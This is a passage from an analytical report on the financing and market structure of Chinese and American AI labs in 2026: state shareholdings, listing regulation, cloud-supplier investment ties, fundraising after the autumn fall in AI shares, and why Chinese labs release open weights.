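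### State shareholders at Moonshot and StepFun

Moonshot's early backers were mostly technology companies and private investment firms. In May 2026, China Mobile joined a $2 billion round led by Meituan's investment arm (*China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*). Two months later, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had sought (*China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026). The national AI fund was reportedly among the main investors in that round (민, 2026, *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*).

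None of these reports gives the size of the state's stakes or any voting terms, so it is unclear whether Moonshot gave up more or less control than DeepSeek. Moonshot has since closed a final private round at a valuation of about $50 billion and plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

StepFun has closer ties to a local government, and those ties have recently become a problem. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment signed a cooperation agreement with StepFun in October 2024 and later became a shareholder. The city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, had made AI central to Shanghai's economic plans. One source told Reuters that nearly every AI company in the city sought his help, such as introductions to investors.

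On 24 November 2026 China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation into Chen Jining. StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers, then suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources. The securities regulator is reviewing investments linked to Chen. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by any of the companies. A company that raises money with an official's help can evidently lose access to investors when that official is investigated, even if the company did nothing wrong.

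### What the state can do with and without shares

A small stake can give the state information, some influence over strategy and a share of any profits. Zhang argues that the national AI fund specifically wants to coordinate DeepSeek's models with the rest of China's AI industry. If DeepSeek designs its widely used models to run well on Chinese chips, more developers will want those chips. Zhang therefore sees the investment as part of building a domestic industry, not just a bet on one company.

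However, when Zhang was writing, DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's chips, and the fund was still finalising its investment. The fund therefore can't have started the cooperation, though it may strengthen it. DeepSeek had a reason to work with Huawei regardless of the fund, because it had difficulty buying foreign chips.

The state can make its most forceful interventions without owning shares. In April 2026, Chinese regulators used the government's authority over foreign deals to order Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Manus has since returned to China, where, Peng reports, it is reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. The order also affected companies that had no plans to sell, because founders and investors can no longer count on a sale to an American company to cash out. This makes Chinese buyers and stock exchanges more important, and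 the government has considerable influence over both.

Later that month China's top economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its clearance, according to Lazarus. The United States had begun restricting its own investors in January 2025, and in October 2026 it issued its first fine under those rules, over a Chinese robotics AI deal. The US rules had already made American money hard for Chinese labs to obtain, so Beijing's instruction probably changed less than it would have a few years earlier.

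Beijing also wants the companies to move their legal base back to China. Many Chinese technology companies belong to a holding company in places like the Cayman Islands, which makes it easier for foreigners to invest. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* reports that the securities regulator signalled, partly because of the Manus deal, that such companies could find it harder to get approval to list. StepFun began dissolving its foreign structure, and Moonshot consulted lawyers about doing the same. The process takes six to twelve months and can make it harder to raise foreign money.

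In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had informally told banks to pause listings. A lab that depends on going public has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with Beijing, even if no state investor owns shares in it.

### Do state shareholders hurt sales abroad?

Founders have a plausible commercial reason to keep the state out. Graylin and colleagues found that an increasing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from outside China, while text models earn little at home. Foreign customers with sensitive data may avoid a supplier in which the Chinese government holds a stake. CIW warns companies considering business with DeepSeek that they would in effect be dealing with Beijing as well as Liang.

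There is little evidence that founders act on this worry. Liang turned down all outside money before 2026, then gave the national fund better terms than he gave Tencent. 世界新聞網 explains the lack of votes as a way to protect the independence of DeepSeek's research and does not mention foreign sales. The refusals it reports came from state investors who disliked Liang's terms. It is also unclear how much a 5% stake would matter to a foreign customer who already worries about Chinese law or about sending data to China. Customers can avoid sending data to China by downloading open weights and running the model on their own computers.

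### How well does the state place its money?

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to a count by the data company PitchBook, reported by Lazarus. The count doesn't reflect how much the state invested, so DeepSeek's first round would count as one government-linked deal even though the state supplied only 2% of the money. The increase is still striking because the market was shrinking. Chinese AI deals have totalled $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of the 2021 peak. DeepSeek's second round alone was larger than that annual total.

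RAND found that the Chinese state allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently, but still expected state support to speed up Chinese AI overall, particularly through research, talent and subsidised compute. Misallocated chips are probably a more serious problem for China than misallocated money, because investors have offered the best labs more money than they asked for, while export controls limit how many advanced chips China can get.

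Beraja and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how the state picks companies. Government funds often invest through other funds, which hides where their money ends up. The researchers combined two commercial investment databases with China's company register and traced the money through up to four layers of funds, linking more than 90% of the investments to specific companies. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies up to mid-2023. About 73% of the money had passed through intermediaries.

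The paper describes its $912 billion total in one place as the amount invested and in another as the government funds' total capital, so it is safest to treat the figure as an upper limit on spending. About 23% of the funds' investment went to AI companies, which would be at most $210 billion. The paper's definition of an AI company is also very broad. It covers 1.4 million registered firms, only a tiny fraction of which could have trained a frontier model.

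To compare government and private investors, the researchers counted the major AI software products each company had made before it received investment and by 2023. Government funds chose companies that had made fewer products, but these companies then increased their output faster than companies with private backing. They also outperformed companies without government investment, even after the researchers adjusted for their different starting points. Government funds were more active in poorer inland regions, where private investors are scarce, so they may have found promising companies that others overlooked.

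Of the 9,623 AI companies in this part of the study by Beraja and colleagues, 4,115 received both government and private money. The government invested first in 71% of those cases, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study from Stanford's SCCEI. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had arrived through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the government's choice is a more valuable signal than its money. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software, because private investors had less other evidence to judge them by.

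These results make it hard to argue that Chinese officials simply waste money on weak companies, but they don't establish that the investments were worth the cost. Doubling output is much easier for a company with two products than for one with 50, and the number of products is a poor measure of their quality. The investment databases may also overrepresent successful deals. Private investors might follow the government because its backing brings contracts and easier approvals, even if the technology is ordinary. SCCEI likewise considers it unclear whether the gains in innovation justify the spending. The data end in 2023, so they don't cover the state's investments in the giant funding rounds of 2026.

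### Is Beijing choosing champions, or do labs need the state?

Lazarus describes the large state-backed funding rounds as financing for companies the government has identified as national champions. Another interpretation is that the labs turn to the state because they cannot otherwise get enough compute.

The timing of the investments counts against a strong version of the first reading. Beraja and colleagues found that government money usually arrived before private money, but the state backed Moonshot and DeepSeek after they had already succeeded. Moonshot had private backers from early on and was already worth billions of dollars when the known state investors joined in 2026. DeepSeek was world-famous before it took any outside money. The national AI fund also reportedly owns part of both labs, which compete directly, while Shanghai has supported StepFun and MiniMax. Beijing may be building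 up a group of leading companies, but it doesn't seem to have picked a single winner.

민 reports that seven government departments also plan to award 24 innovation projects in AI and related fields by open competition. They will judge applicants on technical ability and commercial promise before company size or number of patents.

The second reading is right that the labs are short of compute, but this does not mean that they lacked private investors. Yap (2026) estimates in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that Chinese AI start-ups have access to about a tenth of the funds available in the United States. Yet DeepSeek and Moonshot both raised far more than they first sought, and DeepSeek could turn away state investors who wanted better terms. If the labs brought in the state because of compute, they probably wanted access to it more than cash. China Mobile and China Telecom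 own data centres, and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC also invested in DeepSeek's second round. 凤凰网 describes closer links with such companies as an opportunity for DeepSeek, but does not report that any of them promised it chips.

Liang's terms also depended on a strong market. AI shares have since fallen sharply, and the regulator has reportedly slowed new listings. If DeepSeek cannot list in 2027 and private investors become more cautious, state-owned companies may be among the few able to finance another round of this size, and they could more easily demand voting rights.

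## How is competition among Western developers organised?

American AI developers raise far more money than Chinese ones, but fewer of them compete for the lead. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are regularly at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI rent their chips from a small group of companies, some of which own shares in them or build rival models. The American frontier is therefore probably more concentrated than the Chinese one, although most of the debate about consolidation has focused on China.

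### Three companies at the frontier

By Epoch AI's estimates, the three companies that Gul places at the American frontier also had about three-quarters of the compute used by the five largest American developers at the end of 2025.

The three get their money in different ways. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, OpenAI still raises money privately, and Google can draw on the advertising profits of its parent, Alphabet. Most of the figures in the table come from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

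| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet (owner of Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $1.6 trillion, early December | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round | Less than $3.6 trillion, 19 November |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | $127.6 billion, including $30.7 billion from cloud computing |
| Profit or loss | Operating loss of $0.7 billion, first half of 2026 | Operating loss of about $13.5 billion, third quarter | Net profit of $26.2 billion, third quarter |
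| Cash and similar assets | About $230 billion | More than $130 billion | $265 billion |
| Future spending commitments | About $266 billion for compute, plus $321 billion in leases that have not started | About $750 billion for compute by 2030 | $1.08 trillion, some of it after 2031 |

The valuations aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's $1.6 trillion counts only existing shares. Including employees' options and restricted shares would have raised its value on the first day of trading from $1.3 trillion to about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Private companies' valuations usually include such shares, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably larger than it looks. Alphabet's figure is only an upper limit, because Gulf News ranked Nvidia third among large American companies at $3.6 trillion and gave no value for Alphabet.

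Revenue comparisons have a similar problem. AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November and Anthropic's was more than $80 billion. But OpenAI leaves out sales made through other companies' platforms. onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's figure to $61–63 billion, which would cut Anthropic's lead from about 60% to about 30%.

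Alphabet has the highest capital spending because it builds its own data centres. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, so most of their spending on compute appears as running costs and long-term contracts. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

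OpenAI's compute contracts are very large for a company of its size. It forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If revenue then grew by 40% a year, OpenAI would take in $746 billion from 2027 to 2030, almost exactly what it has committed to spend on compute. It would need savings or new investment to cover staff and all other costs. Some of the commitments are not binding, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026), so OpenAI could probably scale them back.

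### Investors that are also suppliers

A cloud company can earn money from an AI lab in several ways. It buys a stake in the lab, the lab spends much of the money renting the cloud company's servers, and the cloud company sells the lab's models to its own customers. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes deals in which cloud companies pay for their stakes partly with computing time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 84% of the American cloud market at the end of 2024, so a lab that needs a very large supplier has few to choose from.

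Anthropic's relationship with Amazon is the clearest example of a Western AI developer depending on a company it competes with. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) describes Amazon as an investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace operator, customer and competitor. At the end of June, Amazon held notes worth $108.6 billion that it could convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

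Anthropic added to these ties when it raised $26 billion alongside its public offering from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, all of which sell chips or computing power. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's, but Google also owns part of Anthropic and rents chips to it. In China, Tencent similarly owns stakes in several labs that compete with its own models.

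These investors have limited formal control. Anthropic's seven founders hold shares with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent body can elect most of the board. DeepSeek's founder also kept control while raising large sums. A supplier's influence comes more from the lab's need for chips, since a lab can't quickly move a large training run to another company's data centres.

The ties also make it harder to judge how healthy the industry is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on that company's chips, the lab reports new funding and the chipmaker reports new sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Outside customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars a month, so the industry doesn't depend entirely on such deals. But if a lab ran short of money, its suppliers' sales would fall, and so would the value of their investments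 in it. Hindustan Times notes that Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer.

### How SpaceX absorbed xAI

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Elon Musk already ran both companies. The purchase consolidated capital by making a specialist AI lab part of a much larger company that could pay for its data centres.

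The combined company has spent heavily on AI, which accounted for $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). SpaceX listed on the stock market in June and eventually raised about $86 billion. It has also acquired Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers.

Despite all this money, xAI has not caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models Sriram describes as overshadowing its Grok models. Most of SpaceX's $7.6 billion in AI revenue for the third quarter came from renting computing capacity to companies including Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Anthropic's contract alone could reach $3 billion a month, or $9 billion a quarter, which is more than that total.

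The purchase secured xAI's finances, but much of the computing capacity SpaceX has built now helps its competitors. Capital and chips evidently aren't enough to produce a leading model. The case also shows that a company can still count as a developer while earning most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity.

### What the autumn fall in AI shares did to financing

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 as investors worried about the cost of the data centre boom. This made it harder to raise money on good terms, but the strongest companies could still raise money.

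In early October, investors thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after seeing its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic then sold its shares for $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. About half of the institutions that applied got no shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The price later fell below $83, but by 3 December it had recovered to 45% above that.

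OpenAI had more trouble. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it has since reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. The lower valuation is still almost 50% above the $852 billion of its previous round. Investors also had complaints specific to OpenAI. Its annualised revenue in September was nearly $20 billion below the figure it had given them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI is not in immediate danger, because its existing cash would last more than two years at its third-quarter rate of loss. But if it eventually had to spend much less on training, the number of American companies at the frontier could fall from three to two.

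Large technology companies are also raising outside money, despite their profits. Alphabet's spending on equipment exceeded the cash from its operations for the second quarter in a row. During the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Meta is aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, as Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported. Alibaba is also raising outside money, on a smaller scale, with a plan to sell HK$80 billion of new shares.

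### Is American investment really 23 times China's?

Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). These figures cover only part of AI funding. Our World in Data, which republishes the Stanford series, explains that the data focuses on private-market deals such as venture capital and private equity.

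The best-known omission from the comparison is state capital. Chinese government guidance funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. It also cites the Stanford report's own warning that its comparison understates Chinese spending. Spread evenly, the investment comes to about $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's 2025 total would reduce the American lead from 23 times to about 14 times. The adjustment could be larger, since the funds probably invested more in recent years, although little of the money went to frontier developers.

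The figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own profits and borrowing, which probably matters more. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $18 billion on AI equipment and buildings in one quarter of 2026, more than all private AI investment in China in 2025. Alphabet spent nearly three times as much as the two combined in the third quarter. American companies are still far ahead on this measure, but by much less than 23 to one.

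In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised at least $229 billion, between six and seven times the roughly $35 billion that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai raised. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in the year, and Anthropic raised about $107 billion in November. This comparison includes stock market money, which the Stanford figures exclude. American labs can also buy more compute with each dollar, because export controls have pushed up the price of advanced Nvidia chips in China.

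### Western open-weight models

Chinese companies publish most of the very large open-weight models. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China, four in the United States and eight elsewhere had released an original open-weight model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count leaves out Anthropic and other companies that keep their large models closed.

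Several Western companies are trying to offer an alternative by publishing their models' weights. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Nvidia also publishes the weights of its Nemotron models.

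Amazon and Nvidia can afford to give models away because Amazon earns money from renting out servers and Nvidia from selling chips, whichever company's models run on them. They may also hope to win customers who would otherwise choose a Chinese model. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports growing demand for American open-weight models, because businesses want low prices and a model that no supplier can switch off.

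Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to rely on. Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage-based charges, and kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers. If it published Claude's weights, Amazon could run the model and keep the money, just as Tencent's cloud service sells DeepSeek's models. The newest models are especially valuable, since those less than six months old generated more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter.

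Safety is another reason for keeping weights closed, since a developer can't take them back once they are published. Google keeps its best Gemini models closed but publishes smaller ones called Gemma, and OpenAI published two smaller models in 2025. This pattern fits commercial motives at least as well as safety ones, because companies give away the models that are hardest to charge for.

Open weights do not necessarily ruin a lab's margins. DeepSeek publishes its model weights and still reported a gross margin of 82.9%, close to Anthropic's 85%. But Huxiu estimates that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have a combined annual revenue of about $2 billion, roughly what Anthropic earned in eleven days of the third quarter.

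### What the US government contributes

The US government supports AI companies mainly by buying from them and making it easier for them to build and export. According to Stanford HAI, its AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, equal to about 7% of American private AI investment in 2025 alone. Federal agencies also buy ordinary cloud computing, with contracts worth roughly $7 billion in the 2022 financial year. Much of this money goes to the few cloud companies that also supply and invest in the labs.

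President Donald Trump signed two AI orders in July 2025. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) directs agencies to look for ways to shorten environmental reviews of large data centres and to make federal land available for them. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) created a programme to help groups of American companies sell chips, data centres, models and applications abroad as a package. Rhodium Group doubts that foreign governments will readily give up control over their technology in return for access to American systems.

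The White House has also given political support to private projects. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced their Stargate data centre venture at the White House in January 2025, with plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, according to Stanford HAI.

Washington has considerable power over the leading American companies because there are so few of them. Jernite and colleagues point to contract disputes and national-security designations involving Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and argue that pressure on one or two companies can affect the entire industry. Beijing would have to pressure many more labs to have the same effect.

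### Which frontier is more concentrated?

Frontier AI development is more concentrated in the US than in China by number of competitors, with three leading companies compared with about ten. Cloud computing is also less concentrated in China. According to Jernite and colleagues, Alibaba leads the Chinese market for AI cloud services, but ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all have significant shares.

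The comparison is partly unfair because American companies have to meet a higher standard to be counted. China's ten labs lead a group that trails the frontier by some months. If xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are also counted, the United States has about seven serious developers, which is much closer to China's ten. Concentration hasn't ended competition. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, and in September OpenAI halved the prices it charges developers.

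| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Three leaders, or about seven by a looser standard | About ten leading labs, some months behind the American leaders |
| Main source of capital | Stock market and private investors, cloud and chip suppliers, and the profits of large technology companies | Technology companies, founders and private investors, with a growing share from the state |
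| Openness | Leaders keep their best weights closed; Amazon and Nvidia publish theirs | Most leading labs publish their best weights; ByteDance mostly does not |
| Revenue | Anthropic $17.0 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion in one quarter | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot about $2 billion a year combined |
| Government role | Customer, regulator and promoter of data centres and exports | Investor, customer and regulator, with power over foreign investment and listings |

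## Why do Chinese labs give their models away, and who uses them?

Most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights mainly for commercial reasons. They earn little from text models at home, and open weights win them users abroad. Scarce compute and government encouragement are further reasons to publish. Publishing also lets rivals reuse each other's research, which gives separate companies some of the benefits of a merger. Chinese models now lead in downloads and on at least one large marketplace, but their developers earn far less than the leading American ones.

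### What an open-weight release includes

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. According to DeepSeek's model card (2026), the weights and code are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. DeepSeek also published a long technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which explains the design and much of the training process.

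DeepSeek's V4 release leaves out the training data, which the company describes only in general terms as public internet text, licensed material and question-and-answer pairs that its researchers produced. Rivals can therefore run, test and adapt V4, but they can't repeat its training. AI Proem's *Part 1*, a newsletter article about V4's effect on the industry, adds that rivals may lack the full training recipe and the code that makes the model run well on Huawei's chips.

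### Why do the labs publish their weights?

The commercial explanation starts with weak demand at home. Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Graylin and colleagues found that video generation is an exception, but for text the labs look abroad, where many customers have doubts about a Chinese supplier. Open weights let these customers keep their data out of China, test the model thoroughly and keep using it if someone cuts off the service. Such a cutoff happened in the summer of 2026, when a brief ban stopped overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026).

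A lab can still earn money from a model it has given away by running it for customers. Running a very large model takes expensive chips and constant maintenance, so most customers prefer to pay someone else. AI Proem compares this to open-source software companies, which give away code and charge for a managed service. But the lab competes with cloud companies such as Tencent that sell the same model, so it has to run the model more cheaply or more reliably than they do.

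Releasing open models can also help labs recruit. Luong argues that popular open models made new labs such as Moonshot and MiniMax well known, which attracted staff, investors and customers. There is little evidence for the effect on staff, and DeepSeek lost researchers to its rivals even though it was the most famous open lab in the world.

Another possible motive is to lower the price of what rivals sell. Alibaba and Tencent can use cheap models to improve their cloud services, shops and games, so they may gain even if nobody makes much money from the models. This motive fits DeepSeek and Moonshot less well, because models are their main product. But once one company gives away a strong model, its competitors find it harder to charge for a closed one, so some labs have probably opened their models only because others did so first. Baidu's chief executive used to argue for closed models,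 but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under pressure from successful open rivals, according to a Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

A lab without enough chips to serve all its potential customers loses less by releasing its model openly and letting them run it elsewhere. AI Proem reports that before V4, some Chinese labs raised prices partly to turn away users they could not serve.

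Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between American restrictions and open AI. They counted forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to modify it. Around major US policy events, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. That is about one extra fork per Chinese project every seven weeks. The result covers programmers' use of open software, not labs' decisions to release it. Jin and colleagues also note that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls escalated. The chip shortage has therefore probably strengthened an existing practice.

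The Chinese state supports open models. According to Luong, the 2021 five-year plan and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 both support open-source technology, and the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressuring them to keep their model weights private. They described Alibaba's choice to keep certain models closed as a business decision.

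This denial doesn't rule out pressure to publish. The labs' behaviour is better evidence on that point. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed without any known penalty, and ByteDance keeps most of its models closed. The government seems to encourage open release without requiring it. Its preference may be changing, because reports in July described possible export limits on China's most capable models.

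Commercial motives explain these exceptions as well as the general pattern. Alibaba and ByteDance already have many customers they can sell a closed model to. A young lab with few customers loses fewer sales by giving its model away, and it benefits more from the attention.

### How rivals reuse each other's research

AI Proem compares China's labs to departments of one large company. The labs compete for customers and investors, but each can build on the technical advances the others publish. The history of one DeepSeek invention shows how this works.

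When a language model produces a new token, it weighs the earlier ones by relevance, a process called attention. In the standard method, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model must also keep a record of each earlier token in memory.

1. **DeepSeek finds a cheaper method.** In 2025 it introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model reads only the highest-scoring ones. In tests described in *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026), it selected 2,048 tokens at each layer, which would be under 2% of a text of 128,000 tokens.
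2. **DeepSeek publishes it.** Other labs can read how the method works and examine a finished model that uses it.
3. **Z.ai adopts it.** Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) estimates that the method cuts the computation for attention in long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Z.ai adapted its model with 20 billion tokens of training, compared with the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.
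4. **Z.ai improves it.** In GLM-5.2, the indexer runs at only some of the model's layers, and neighbouring layers reuse its choices.
5. **DeepSeek builds on its own method and borrows from others.** V4 combines sparse attention with new ways of compressing the model's memory. DeepSeek also trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting weights that other researchers published in 2024 and Z.ai had already used for GLM-4.5.

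The difference in training tokens probably exaggerates how much Z.ai saved, because DeepSeek may have used more tokens than it needed. Z.ai also tested several alternatives on a smaller model before concluding that DeepSeek's method was more accurate. Even so, Z.ai didn't have to invent a method, because it started with one that already worked in a large model.

V4 alternates between two kinds of attention. The first merges the records of every four tokens into one, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, so a text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 records. It then uses sparse attention to select a small number of these to read. The second merges many more tokens into each record but reads all the records. Both also read the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these are usually the most relevant.

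With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for its records. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the memory. The memory saving especially helps labs with few chips, since each chip can handle more long conversations at once.

DeepSeek also worked on running V4 on Chinese chips. It divided the model's work so that chips can calculate while they exchange data. This made general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times faster on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek published a version of the code that runs on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. It doesn't mention publishing a Huawei version in its report, so a rival that wants one may have to write it from the description.

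People in the industry told AI Proem that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips. The delay is unconfirmed. AI Proem argues that most other labs could not have delayed a release that long. Z.ai had already done similar work, adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, by February.

Sharing research this way gives the labs less than a merger would, because they don't pool chips, data or customers, and each still pays for its own large training runs. They also have to wait for a rival to publish before they can learn from its work. American labs can read the same reports but keep most of their own methods private, so the Chinese labs give them more than they get back.

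The arrangement also makes the other labs dependent on DeepSeek. People at Chinese labs told AI Proem that they were moving researchers to coding, agents and other work closer to the finished product while waiting for DeepSeek to publish more basic improvements. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, perhaps because new shareholders wanted higher profits, its rivals would have to do some of that research themselves.

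### The "two loops"

Luong argues in a March 2026 paper that open models create two cycles of improvement that reinforce each other. In the first, which is digital, a lab publishes a model, developers adapt it and publish their versions, and the improvements attract more users and developers. For example, a small video-captioning model that ByteDance built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models became the most downloaded model in late 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

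The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. When companies use AI in their operations, they generate data that nobody could collect from the internet. They use this data to improve the models, which makes the models useful in more places. Small models connect the two loops because a factory can adapt them cheaply and run them on modest hardware. Luong concludes that American chip controls have little effect on the second loop because it doesn't depend on the most advanced chips.

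Jin and colleagues provide good evidence for the first part of this argument. They found that the best adapted versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on tests of reasoning and knowledge, with the largest gains among small models. But Alibaba benefits from an improved version of Qwen only if the developer shares it, and a company that adapts Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to.

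The second loop is more speculative. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong that cut its repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year by using AI and high-definition cameras to inspect its products. This shows that the technology is useful, but not that the data reached anyone who builds models. Luong also quotes Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered", and notes that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data. A factory in Germany or Mexico can download the same Qwen model, so any Chinese advantage would have to come from having more factories and making better use of their data.

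### How many people use Chinese models?

No single figure covers everyone who uses Chinese models. The first two rows of the table come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the third from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the fourth from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the last from Jin and colleagues.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
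|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | Other download sites, and how much each copy is used |
| New adapted models on Hugging Face, February 2026 | 70% built on Chinese models | Versions that companies keep private |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | About 53% from leading Chinese models | Customers who buy directly from developers or cloud companies |
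| AI research papers that used one model family, 2026 | 44% used an open-weight family, and 22% used Qwen | Commercial use |
| US patents | Almost no references to Chinese models | Companies that use Chinese models without naming them |

China's lead in downloads comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. About three-quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

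Lambert and Brand also compared models with others of similar size. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. American companies can evidently still attract many users when they publish a large model.

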